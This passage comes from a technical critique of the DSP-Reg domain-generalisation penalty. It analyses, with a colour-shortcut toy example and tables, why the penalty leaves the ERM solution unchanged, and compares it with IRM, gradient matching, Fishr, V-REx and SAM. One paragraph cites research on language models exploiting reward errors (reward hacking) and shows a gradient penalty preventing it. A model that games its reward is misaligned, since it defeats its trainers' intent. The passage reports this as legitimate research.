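| Shape only | Shape | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Colour only | Colour | 0.15 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With both features available, the bound is lower for the shortcut than for shape. Restricting the class helps, as Han and colleagues suggest, in that the bound falls to 0.75 with shape alone. But restricting it to colour also brings the divergence to zero. The two restrictions differ in λ, which nobody can compute without labels from the test domain. Ben-David and colleagues say that when λ is large, training on the source domain can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the target. DSP-Reg doesn't restrict the class anyway, because its penalty raises the training objective at some parameter values without excluding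 any function.

A more charitable reading is that the divergence is measured on the network's internal features instead of on the images. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) points out that this divergence depends on the layers that compute the features, and can be small if they provide a suitable representation. Training could therefore reduce it. To use this argument, Han and colleagues would have to show that a lower c_k makes the features of different domains more alike, including those of a domain absent from training. The λ term would also remain a problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the joint error of any method that works by making representations invariant.

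*Moment Alignment* (2025), which covers matching gradients and Hessians between domains, derives a bound for an unseen domain under the assumption that the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. That assumption would exclude the two-feature example, where colour agrees with the label far less often in the test domain than in any mixture of A and B.

### Whether a single weight is the right unit

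In the examples so far, each feature has its own weight. In a deep network, one weight may serve many features, and one feature may be spread over many weights. Since c_k depends on how the model is parameterised, it matters whether individual weights are a natural choice of parameters.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on small language models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most in a text, and had another language model write short rules describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

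| Network | Weights with a rule that passed |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary network | 0.4% |
| Ordinary network trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Network trained on the same stories with about 98% of weights forced to zero | 9.6% |
| Network trained on code with about 99% of weights forced to zero | 15.0% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They are lower limits because the rules could refer only to the words in the text, not their meaning. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, the ResNet-50 trained with DSP-Reg is an ordinary dense network, and almost no weight in the dense language models had a role that a short rule could describe.

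Other researchers look for directions in parameter space, each of which changes many weights at once. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) expect, for example, that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single vector in parameter space implements it. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a trained network's parameters into vectors that add up to the original. They optimise for simple vectors and for needing as few of them as possible on any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors, including a model whose mechanisms ran across layers.

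The method needed too much compute for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same aims with less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed that approach further and decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces found in the model's attention layers, which move information between words, spanned several of the layers' built-in subunits.

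There is no settled way to find these directions in a large network. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix can be split up in many ways and that the weights alone don't determine which is right, so they also use the activations, the values that the network computes on real inputs. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They tested the components by giving a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth from a different component, and asking it to pick the odd one out. For the 2-billion-parameter model they decomposed, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than chance.

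The sensitivity extends easily to a direction v in parameter space by averaging ‖J_θ·v‖² over a domain, where J_θ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the parameters. Choosing v is harder. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one candidate method, which finds directions by reconstructing per-example gradients and so starts from nearly the same data as DSP-Reg.

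Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied image networks at a coarser scale. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks of layers, and trained some blocks on clean images and the others on images with a shortcut, such as a watermark that matched the class. No single block accounted for all the damage from the shortcut. Early blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, while later ones mostly lost features that would have been useful on clean images. A few weights within each block could still be responsible, but looking for the shortcut in one place would miss much of it.

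### A defence of the index

A defender of DSP-Reg can concede that a high c_k does not prove a parameter is domain-specific and still defend the method. The penalty is soft, so c_k only has to be higher for domain-specific parameters on average. Most of the photo datasets contain mainly diversity shift, which c_k can detect. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that invariant risk minimisation helps little when only the distribution of inputs changes, so the two methods could be useful for different kinds of shift.

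A parameter that carries both stable and domain-specific features can still show uneven sensitivity. Suppose that a parameter affects the score equally through a stable feature, which is ±1 in both domains, and an unrelated texture feature, which is ±1 in A and 0 in B. Its sensitivities are in the ratio 2 to 1, so c = 1/3, compared with 0 for the stable feature alone and 1 for texture alone. The signal is weaker, but it remains unless the parameter also carries a feature specific to B that cancels it. It would be stronger if networks kept useful features and shortcuts in mostly separate weights. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that they are separate, with one group of neurons for each.

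Han and colleagues also have some direct evidence from PACS, where DSP-Reg reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% without the penalty. When they set every c_k to 1, so that all parameters got the same weight, most of the gain disappeared and accuracy was 85.8%. This suggests the index carries useful information, but the change may also have affected the penalty's strength. They kept the penalty's overall multiplier fixed, so if most c_k are below 1, setting them all to 1 makes the whole penalty stronger, and they found in a separate test that too strong a penalty lowers accuracy. Shuffling the c_k values among the parameters would be a better control, because it would keep the same set of weights and change only which parameters get the high ones.

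## What the penalty does to training

The index c_k affects the network only through the term that DSP-Reg adds to the loss. That term multiplies each index by a squared gradient, so its effect depends on both.

### The objective and the algorithm

Han and colleagues train the network to minimise

L(θ) + λ · Σ_k c_k · g_k²

Here L is the average loss over all the training domains, g_k is the entry of the pooled gradient for parameter k, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Their algorithm has five steps:

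1. Set every c_k to 1.
2. Every second epoch, estimate each parameter's sensitivity in each domain and recompute c_k. Keep these values fixed until the next update.
3. Take a batch of images from the mixed training domains and compute its loss and gradient.
4. Square each entry of the gradient, multiply it by c_k and add up the results.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss plus λ times this sum, then move on to the next batch.

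The first update of c_k comes in epoch 2, so the penalty treats all parameters alike in the first epoch. Han and colleagues use λ = 0.001, batches of 32 and the Adam optimiser. On PACS they tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and updates every one to four epochs, and chose the settings above because they worked best.

The paper says the penalty encourages the network to rely on domain-invariant parameters and suppresses domain-specific ones, but g_k measures how much the loss would change if a parameter moved a little, not how much the network relies on that parameter. A parameter can affect every prediction and still have g_k = 0 because it is already at its best value. At the ERM solution of the two-feature example, the colour weight of 1.73 decides the prediction whenever colour and shape disagree, even though its pooled derivative is zero.

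### Why the ERM solution stays stationary

To see what the penalty does, differentiate it with respect to some parameter θ_j while holding c_k fixed. The derivative of g_k is H_kj, an entry of the Hessian of L, so the derivative of the penalty is Σ_k 2·c_k·g_k·H_kj. For all parameters together, this is

gradient of the penalty = 2H(c∗g)

where c∗g is the vector with entries c_k·g_k. The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

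g + 2λH(c∗g)

If g is zero, both terms are zero, so when every step uses all the training data, every stationary point of ERM is also a stationary point of DSP-Reg. A minimum also stays a minimum, because the penalty is zero there and can't be negative anywhere. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, proved this for the unweighted version, in which every c_k is the same, and noted that such a penalty doesn't help training escape from a local minimum. The same argument works when the squares are weighted. It would also work if we differentiated through c_k, since the index is bounded and the penalty would still be zero wherever g is zero.

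In the two-feature example, the logistic loss is convex and the ERM solution is its only minimum. DSP-Reg with full batches has the same minimum for any λ, so the model would still rely on colour. Even a perfect index, with c equal to 1 for colour and 0 for shape, wouldn't help, because the penalty would be λ times the square of colour's pooled derivative, which is zero at the ERM solution.

The penalty averages colour's two derivatives, −0.043 and +0.043, before squaring, so the result is zero even though the domains disagree at that point. Invariant risk minimisation and gradient-mean matching use each domain's gradient separately, so they can move the solution.

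The penalty could in principle create new stationary points where g isn't zero, but only if the two terms of the gradient cancel. That requires a direction in which the loss curves sharply downwards, which a convex loss doesn't have. With λ = 0.001 and three training domains, the Hessian would need an eigenvalue of about −350 or lower.

### How the penalty changes the path

The penalty can still affect how training reaches a solution. Consider a single parameter with curvature h. The gradient of the objective is then

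g · (1 + 2λ·c·h)

Where the loss curves upwards, h is positive and the penalty makes the step larger. A parameter with a high index therefore moves towards its ERM value faster instead of being suppressed. The penalty slows it down only where the loss curves downwards.

The two-feature example behaves the same way. Both weights start at zero, where the pooled derivatives are −0.25 for shape and −0.35 for colour. With the perfect index, the penalty adds about −0.00006 to shape's derivative and −0.00018 to colour's, so the model initially learns shape 0.02% faster and colour 0.05% faster. These changes are tiny because λ and the curvature are small. With a curvature of 100, the step for a parameter with c = 1 would be 20% larger, although Adam would offset some of this by rescaling each parameter's steps.

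Weight decay, a common extra term that pulls every parameter towards zero, complicates the stationary-point result. It keeps the parameters slightly away from the minimum of L, so the pooled gradient is no longer zero where training settles, and the penalty can move the solution. For a single parameter near a minimum, the penalty moves the solution back towards the ERM value, more strongly when c_k is high, so it partly offsets weight decay on the parameters it is supposed to discourage.

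The path matters more when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts a·b·x from an input x, using two parameters a and b. With one training example (x, y), every pair with a·b = y/x has zero loss. Their unweighted penalty is proportional to (a² + b²) times the loss, so it steers training towards solutions where a and b are both small. Adding DSP-Reg's weights changes the penalty to

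2x² · (c_a·b² + c_b·a²) · loss

A high index for a thus penalises large values of b. The derivative of the output with respect to a is b·x, so a smaller b makes the output less sensitive to a. In a deep network, the penalty might similarly shrink the connections that carry a domain-specific feature to the output, which is probably the best case for the method. But the effect fades as the loss approaches zero, and in this model every solution makes the same predictions. The penalty could help on a new domain only if the change in training path led to a solution that uses different features.

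### Noise from mini-batches

Real training uses small batches. As with the batch estimates of sensitivity, the expected square of a batch gradient is g_k² + Var_k/B, where Var_k is now the variance of single-example derivatives across the pooled data and B is the batch size. Near a solution, g_k² is close to zero but Var_k/B remains, so the penalty acts mainly on gradient noise, with more weight on parameters whose c_k is high. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) derive the unweighted version of this result in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They point out that the noise can shift the minima unless the model is large enough to fit every training example. In that case, the noise is zero at the solution because all the single-example gradients are zero there.

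The noise term could therefore do what the full-batch penalty cannot. In the two-feature example it doesn't. Compare the ERM solution with the model that uses shape alone (w1 = ln 3, w2 = 0):

| Pooled over domains A and B | ERM solution | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared derivative, either weight | 0.109 | 0.1875 |
| Squared pooled derivative, shape weight | 0 | 0 |
| Squared pooled derivative, colour weight | 0 | 0.069 |
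| Variance, shape weight | 0.109 | 0.1875 |
| Variance, colour weight | 0.109 | 0.119 |
| Expected squared batch derivative (B = 32), shape weight | 0.0034 | 0.0059 |
| Expected squared batch derivative (B = 32), colour weight | 0.0034 | 0.0726 |

With c fixed and equal for the two weights, the noise is lower at the ERM solution than at the shape-only solution, and so is the whole penalty. This is because the shape-only model makes large errors on the quarter of examples where shape predicts the wrong label. These examples contribute three quarters of its average squared derivative. Colour predicts most of them correctly, so a model that uses colour has smaller gradients.

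The ERM solution has the lowest average squared derivative that any weights can achieve. This average is the Brier score, the average squared probability of the wrong label. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, as they do for the pooled data at the ERM solution. That solution therefore minimises the loss, the squared pooled gradient and the average squared derivative, so random batches do not move the minimum, whatever the values of c_k, λ and B. A deep network can behave differently, because training also changes its features and can reduce the noise by making the output less sensitive to some parameters.

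An up-to-date index would differ between the two solutions. At the ERM solution, the loss version of c is 0.23 for both weights. With shape alone, the model makes the same errors in A and B, so c is zero and the penalty disappears. But the algorithm treats c as a constant when it computes an update, so the possibility of lowering c doesn't affect the weights. The effect would be negligible anyway, because the expected penalty at the ERM solution is only about 0.0000016, whereas moving to shape alone raises the loss by 0.21. λ would have to be above 130 for the penalty to outweigh that increase.

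Disagreement between the domains adds only slightly to the noise term. The variance of pooled examples is the variance within each domain plus the variance between the domains' average gradients. For colour at the ERM solution, the between-domain variance is 0.043² ≈ 0.002, less than 2% of the total, and the penalty divides it by the batch size. This contribution disappears if every batch contains the same number of examples from each domain.

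### Gradient-norm, Fisher and sharpness penalties

With every c_k equal to 1, DSP-Reg's penalty is the squared length of the gradient, which researchers have studied as a general aid to training. Barrett and Dherin showed that ordinary gradient descent already contains such a penalty. A step of size η, the learning rate, follows the slope at its starting point and ignores how the slope changes on the way. For small η, the resulting path is close to the one that infinitely small steps would take on the modified loss

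L + (η/4) · Σ_k g_k²

DSP-Reg's λ of 0.001 is therefore comparable to the built-in penalty of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.004. The comparison is rough because the derivation doesn't cover Adam.

Smith and colleagues added this kind of penalty explicitly while training an image network on CIFAR-10, with the same batch size as DSP-Reg. It clearly improved test accuracy at a small learning rate. The best multiplier for the squared batch gradient was about 0.004, four times DSP-Reg's multiplier for a parameter with c_k = 1. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so domain shift did not cause the improvement. An accuracy gain from DSP-Reg could also come partly from a general benefit of penalising gradients, so the comparison with all c_k set to 1 matters.

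Near a solution, Var_k is the empirical Fisher information of parameter k, so the noise term is a weighted sum of the Fisher diagonal divided by the batch size. Han and colleagues describe their penalty as a weighted Fisher penalty in general, but this is accurate only where the pooled gradient is small. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) penalised the unweighted sum, called the trace, and found that this can significantly improve generalisation. Their penalty limits memorisation by slowing learning on wrongly labelled examples more than on correctly labelled ones. Learning a shortcut is a different problem from memorisation, because colour in the two-feature example is a simple pattern that holds for 85% of the training data.

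Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters where the loss stays low after a small change. At each step it moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. To a first approximation, the loss at the shifted point is L + ρ·‖g‖, where L is the loss at the original parameters and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient there. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) therefore treats SAM as a special case of penalising the gradient's length, though not the best one.

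This approximation fails at a minimum, where g is zero but the loss nearby may still rise steeply. *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the largest gradient within a distance ρ of the parameters. For one parameter with curvature h, the gradient at distance ρ from a minimum is h·ρ, so this measure is high at a sharp minimum. The full-batch version of DSP-Reg's penalty is zero at every minimum, whether sharp or flat.

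### Whether flatter solutions transfer to new domains

If the penalty does lead the network to flatter solutions, this helps on new domains only if flatter solutions hold up better under domain shift. In the two-feature example, the flatter model is the one that relies on the colour shortcut. The pooled loss has a curvature of 0.109 along each weight at the ERM solution, compared with 0.1875 at the solution that uses shape alone. For logistic regression with these features, the curvature is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This average is small when the model is confident, and the shortcut makes the model more confident.

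Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, analyse the question more generally. They assume that the training domains and any new domains are random draws from the same population of domains. They then estimate how much worse a trained model is, on average over that population, than the best possible one. For a model with one parameter, the main terms are

s²/(2Kh) + σ²h/2

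where K is the number of training domains, h is the average curvature, s² is the variance of the domain gradients at the best parameter value, and σ² is the variance of random noise in the parameter. The second term is smaller when the loss is flatter. The first is smaller when the domains agree, but also when the loss is steeper. A steep loss keeps the domains' own best values close together, because a given difference between gradients corresponds to a shorter distance.

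Flatness doesn't guarantee agreement. If s² = 1 and h = 0.01, the loss is very flat but s²/h is 100. If h is 100 instead, s²/h falls to 0.01 but the loss is sharp. Ballas and Diou conclude that a method that targets only one of the two terms can leave the other large. Like the bound in *Moment Alignment*, their analysis makes an assumption about new domains that excludes the test domain of the two-feature example.

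Accuracy on the photo datasets suggests that flatness often helps a little. The table shows SAM's gain over ERM in percentage points, using results that Han and colleagues list for a ResNet-50, and results that Ballas and Diou list for a larger network pretrained on images and captions (CLIP):

| Dataset | Gain with ResNet-50 | Gain with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| VLCS | +1.9 | +1.0 |
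| Office-Home | +3.1 | +1.3 |
| Terra Incognita | −2.8 | +0.1 |
| DomainNet | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Average | +1.2 | +0.7 |

The DomainNet gain with ResNet-50 is uncertain because Han and colleagues give ERM's accuracy as 40.9% in their main table and 43.8% in an appendix. The higher figure would reduce the gain to 0.5 points. On Terra Incognita, where the background changes from one camera to the next, SAM made the ResNet-50 worse and barely helped CLIP. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 55.3% there with CLIP, compared with 56.1% for ERM.

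Ballas and Diou's own method, SAGE, modifies SAM and adds random noise to the updates, with more noise when the domain gradients point in different directions. It averaged 78.9% with CLIP, compared with 76.2% for SAM and 75.5% for ERM. On Office-Home, SAM scored 85.4%, SAGE without the noise scored 86.8%, and full SAGE scored 87.1%, so most of SAGE's advantage over SAM on that dataset came from the change to SAM. Ballas and Diou acknowledge they have not proved that either part of SAGE reduces the corresponding term in their formula.

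A related result comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward it trains on. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that gradient length rose when this happened in one of their experiments, and that a gradient penalty prevented the exploitation. Their theory covers rewards that are too high at sharp peaks. They say they have not shown whether the penalty avoids regions that are flat but wrong, and the colour solution in the two-feature example lies in such a region.

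### Computing cost

Applying DSP-Reg's penalty means computing H(c∗g) for every batch. This is a Hessian-vector product, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction c∗g. It doesn't require the full Hessian. One method is to differentiate through the calculation of the gradient itself, which means keeping that calculation in memory. Ackermann and colleagues use a cheaper approximation for the unweighted penalty, and with DSP-Reg's weights it becomes

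H(c∗g) ≈ [∇L(θ + ε·(c∗g)) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ε is here a small step size. This needs a second gradient at a shifted point, so it roughly doubles the computation, as SAM does. Smith and colleagues put the usual overhead of differentiating their penalty at five to ten times.

Han and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown, from 2.9 to 2.8 iterations per second. This adds about 12 milliseconds to an iteration of about 345 milliseconds, an increase of at most about 7% even allowing for rounding. According to the paper, most of the slowdown comes from updating c_k, and the penalty itself adds almost no time because it reuses the gradients of the ordinary loss.

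Reusing the values of g_k is enough to compute the penalty, but not its gradient. In common deep learning software, an ordinary backward pass returns gradients as plain numbers, with no record of how they depend on the parameters. The software therefore treats a penalty built from them as a constant with zero derivative. Adding it would change the reported loss but not the training, so DSP-Reg would be identical to ERM.

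There are other possible explanations for the timings:

- The hardware may have been waiting for images to load, so that it could do the extra work in time that it would otherwise have spent idle. The penalty would then work as described, but the reported overhead would not apply to a faster set-up.
- The code may leave out the Hessian and add 2λ·c_k·g_k to each gradient. This costs almost nothing. It would multiply a parameter's gradient by at most 1.003 on PACS, and Adam would cancel nearly all of that, because it divides each update by the typical size of the parameter's recent gradients.

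Memory use rose by only 1.4 GB, or 6%. That seems low for differentiating through the gradient calculation, but it would fit the approximation that uses a second gradient. However, a penalty with no gradient couldn't have caused the two-point gain on PACS, although differences between training runs could account for some of that gain.

The code would settle the question, but Han and colleagues don't appear to have released it. The paper's only listed version, from 27 January 2026, has no link to code, and there seems to be no public repository. With the code, a first check would be to run a single training step twice from the same parameters and batch, once with λ = 0 and once with λ = 0.001. If the resulting parameters were identical, the penalty would have had no effect.

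## How the penalty relates to invariant risk minimisation and gradient matching

Unlike DSP-Reg, several older methods compare the domains before averaging, so their penalties can change the ERM solution. Han and colleagues present DSP-Reg as related to invariant risk minimisation, one of these methods, but working on parameters instead of representations. Below, R_d is the average loss in domain d, g_d is its gradient, ḡ is the pooled gradient and D is the number of training domains.

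### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier has the lowest possible loss in every domain. Among these representations, IRM looks for the one with the lowest average training loss.

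In the two-feature example, any representation that keeps colour, with or without shape, fails the test because the best colour weight is ln 9 in domain A and ln 4 in domain B. A representation that keeps only shape passes because a weight of ln 3 is best in both domains. IRM therefore discards colour, even though colour lowers the average training loss.

Searching for such a representation directly is hard, because each candidate Φ needs its own best classifier for every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. It lets Φ compute the whole score, fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1, and checks whether a different multiplier t would do better:

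Σ_d [ R_d(Φ) + λ · (∂R_d(t·Φ)/∂t at t = 1)² ]

If the derivative is zero in every domain and the loss is convex, rescaling the scores cannot lower the loss in any domain. IRMv1 thus requires the model's overall confidence to suit each domain. According to *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022), the guarantee that this yields an approximately invariant predictor applies to linear classifiers with convex, differentiable losses, under some further technical assumptions.

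At the ERM solution of the two-feature example, the derivative with respect to t is about −0.058 in A and +0.058 in B. The scores are underconfident in A, where colour is more reliable, and overconfident in B. The penalty, averaged over the two domains, is about 0.0033.

### Matching average gradients

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, penalise differences between the domain gradients:

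(1/D) · Σ_d ‖g_d − ḡ‖²

Gradient-mean matching requires each parameter's mean gradient to be the same in every domain. That shared value doesn't have to be zero.

Koyama and Yamaguchi work through a linear example with a stable feature X1, a target Y = X1 + noise, and an unstable feature X2 = ε·Y + noise, where ε differs between domains. The best stable predictor gives X1 a weight of 1, but the domain gradients match exactly only when X1 has a weight of 2 and X2 a weight of 0. When X1 has a weight of 1, the remaining error Y − X1 is still correlated with Y, and therefore with X2, by an amount that depends on ε. The gradient for X2's weight therefore differs between domains. Raising X1's weight to 2 removes this difference by making the error uncorrelated with Y.

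So the penalty alone would overshoot. Koyama and Yamaguchi's objective corrects for this by measuring the average loss after one more step against the pooled gradient, instead of at the current parameters. With a suitable step size, this step brings the weight back from 2 to 1.

The method also needs accurate gradients. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained on full batches because they could not get good results with smaller ones, and say this prevented them from using larger datasets. In the two-feature example, sampling noise reverses which solution has the lower penalty. With exact gradients, the penalty is 0.0021 at the ERM solution and 0.0014 for shape alone. With random batches of 32 from each domain, the expected penalty rises to 0.0054 at the ERM solution and 0.0062 for shape alone.

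Fish, the method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), uses the inner product of the domain gradients instead. For two domains, its objective is

average loss − λ · g_A·g_B

The inner product is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they conflict. Fish therefore favours parameters at which a step that reduces the loss on one domain also reduces it on the other. In the paper's experiments, Fish and ERM trained on the same sequence of data, and Fish ended with higher normalised inner products on all six datasets, one synthetic and five real. This confirms that Fish aligns gradients but does not show that alignment removes a shortcut.

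### What each penalty takes from the gradients

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) groups Fish and gradient-mean matching together as gradient matching. A simple identity shows how they differ from each other, and how both differ from DSP-Reg:

(1/D) · Σ_d ‖g_d‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + (1/D) · Σ_d ‖g_d − ḡ‖²

To prove this, we write each g_d as ḡ + (g_d − ḡ) and expand ‖g_d‖² into ‖ḡ‖² + 2ḡ·(g_d − ḡ) + ‖g_d − ḡ‖². The middle term averages to zero over the domains because deviations from an average add up to zero.

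The left-hand side is the mean squared domain gradient. The first term on the right is the squared pooled gradient, which measures how far the model is from a stationary point of ERM. The second is the variance of the domain gradients, which measures how much the domains disagree. The penalties use these quantities as follows:

- *Moment Alignment* writes the IRM penalty with the gradient for all the classifier's weights, instead of one multiplier. This version takes the whole left-hand side.
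- Gradient-mean matching takes only the variance.
- DSP-Reg takes only the pooled part, with a weight for each parameter: Σ_k c_k·ḡ_k².
- With two domains, g_A·g_B equals the squared pooled gradient minus the variance. Fish therefore penalises the variance and rewards a large pooled gradient.

DSP-Reg and Fish thus treat the pooled gradient in opposite ways. DSP-Reg also leaves out the variance, which is the only part that measures disagreement between domains. Its index c_k compares the domains, but c_k multiplies a quantity in which their disagreement has already cancelled out.

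### Matching losses

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, doesn't use gradients in its penalty. It adds the variance of the domain losses to the training objective:

average loss + β · Var(R_1, …, R_D)

It requires the model to perform equally well in every training domain. Setting β, the weight on this requirement, to zero gives empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and a very large β makes equal performance the main aim.

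The reasoning behind this is clearer in Minimax-REx, a related method from the same paper that minimises the worst loss over weighted combinations of the training domains. The weights sum to 1, but some can be negative, so the combinations can extrapolate beyond the training data. In the two-feature example, the test domain is 8 times B minus 7 times A, since 8·0.8 − 7·0.9 = 0.1. The ERM solution's loss on this combination is 8·0.423 − 7·0.286 ≈ 1.38, which is its loss in the test domain. With such extreme weights, even a small difference between the training losses produces a large loss. Using shape alone gives a loss of 0.56 in both training domains, so every combination also gives 0.56.

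### Fishr, from gradient variance to curvature

Two domains can have the same average gradient even if their individual examples behave differently. The derivatives might all be 0 in one domain, for instance, and half +1 and half −1 in the other. Fishr compares this spread. For each domain, let v_d list the variance of the single-example derivatives for every parameter, and let v̄ be the average of these lists. The penalty is

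(1/D) · Σ_d ‖v_d − v̄‖²

Ramé and colleagues justify it with an inconsistency score that comes from the paper on AND-mask, one of the gradient masks. Start from trained parameters θ* and consider every θ that a path can reach without changing domain A's loss by more than ε. The score is the largest value of

|R_B(θ) − R_A(θ*)|

over these θ and over all pairs of domains. It is high if parameters that are almost equally good in one domain have a very different loss in another.

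Suppose that A and B share a minimum with the same loss, but that the curvature is 1 in A and 100 in B. Moving the parameter a distance δ raises A's loss by δ²/2, so keeping the increase within ε allows δ² = 2ε. The same movement raises B's loss by 100ε. More generally, Ramé and colleagues show that for small ε the score is the largest value, over pairs of domains, of

R_B(θ*) − R_A(θ*) + ε · (largest ratio of B's curvature to A's along any parameter)

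This assumes that θ* is a minimum in every domain and that the Hessians are diagonal with positive entries. The score falls when the domains' losses and curvatures are more alike. Since computing Hessians during training is expensive, Ramé and colleagues replace them in three steps:

1. Approximate the Hessian with the true Fisher information.
2. Approximate the true Fisher information with the empirical version, which uses the real labels.
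3. Replace the empirical Fisher information with the gradient variance. The two differ by the square of the average gradient, so they agree wherever a domain's gradient is zero.

Ramé and colleagues concede that the second step is not fully justified. The third can also fail, because the domain gradients can be nonzero even when the pooled gradient is zero. In the two-feature example, the second step matters more at the ERM solution. The gap between A and B in average squared derivatives is about six times as large as their gap in curvature, so Fishr would mainly respond to the difference in prediction errors.

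Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this connection and describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to features. For example, if a last-layer feature is 0 or 1, matching the squared derivatives for its weight tends to equalise errors across domains among the examples that have the feature, whereas V-REx equalises only the overall loss.

Fishr starts training with ERM alone and adds its penalty later. It also smooths the gradient variances with a moving average over recent batches, which partly remedies the sampling noise that limited Koyama and Yamaguchi's method.

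### Matching curvature directly

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, compare the Hessians of the last layer without going through gradient variances. With H_d for domain d's Hessian and H̄ for the average, the basic penalty is

(1/D) · Σ_d ‖H_d − H̄‖²

This requires a small change to the classifier to have the same second-order effect on the loss in every domain. Hemati and colleagues support it with a theorem about a source domain and a target domain that have the same best classifier. Near that classifier, both losses are approximately quadratic. If a classifier lies within a distance r of the best one, its excess loss in the target can therefore exceed its excess loss in the source by at most about

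½ · r² · ‖H_target − H_source‖

where r² depends on how close to optimal the classifier is in the source. The theorem doesn't apply to domains A and B with both features, because their best colour weights differ. Hemati and colleagues say that gradient alignment is often necessary to bring the minima together, so both of their methods also include gradient-mean matching.

One method, HGP, matches the products of each domain's Hessian and gradient, H_d·g_d, which take only two backward passes per domain to compute. These products shrink as the gradients approach zero, so they contain little information about curvature at the end of training. The other method, named after Hutchinson's estimator, approximates the diagonal of each Hessian. It multiplies the Hessian by a random vector of +1s and −1s, multiplies the result by the same vector entry by entry, and averages over 100 such vectors per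 domain. The off-diagonal entries cancel on average, which leaves the diagonal.

Curvature alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a stable feature in the two-feature example. The Hessian of a logistic or softmax classifier depends on the features and the predicted probabilities, but not on the true labels. A model that uses only colour or only shape is equally confident on every example, so the diagonal of its Hessian is the same in A and B. The information about labels has to come from the gradient term.

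### The penalties in the two-feature example

The table gives each penalty before it is multiplied by its strength, at the ERM solution (w1 = 1.10, w2 = 1.73) and for shape alone (w1 = 1.10, w2 = 0). "Uncentred" Fishr matches the average squared derivatives instead of the variances. Ramé and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

| Penalty | ERM solution | Shape alone |
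|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, one multiplier | 0.0033 | 0 |
| IRM-type, gradient for both weights | 0.0021 | 0.0703 |
| Gradient-mean matching | 0.0021 | 0.0014 |
| Fish (minus the inner product) | 0.0021 | −0.0675 |
| V-REx | 0.0047 | 0 |
| Fishr, centred | 0.0013 | 0.0004 |
| Fishr, uncentred | 0.0013 | 0 |
| Hessian matching, full | 0.00013 | 0.00018 |
| Hessian matching, diagonal only | 0.00004 | 0 |
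| DSP-Reg with both c_k set to 1 | 0 | 0.0689 |

Some penalties are nonzero for shape alone because the colour weight has a gradient even at zero. Its derivative is −0.300 in A and −0.225 in B, so raising the weight would lower the loss in both domains, but more in A. This difference produces the gradient-mean matching penalty of 0.0014. Centred Fishr subtracts each domain's squared derivative from the average squared derivative, which is 0.1875 in both domains, giving unequal variances of 0.098 in A and 0.137 in B. Uncentred Fishr omits the subtraction, so its values for the two domains are equal.

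The IRMv1 penalty reaches zero because its multiplier only rescales the existing score, so it cannot reintroduce colour when w2 is zero. The version that uses the gradient for both weights includes colour's derivative, and its penalty is more than 30 times as high when the model uses only shape as it is at the ERM solution.

Comparing two points doesn't show where training would settle, but this example is small enough to work that out:

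- **IRMv1:** The penalty is zero only for shape alone and when both weights are zero. Shape alone has the lower loss, so a strong enough penalty leads to it.
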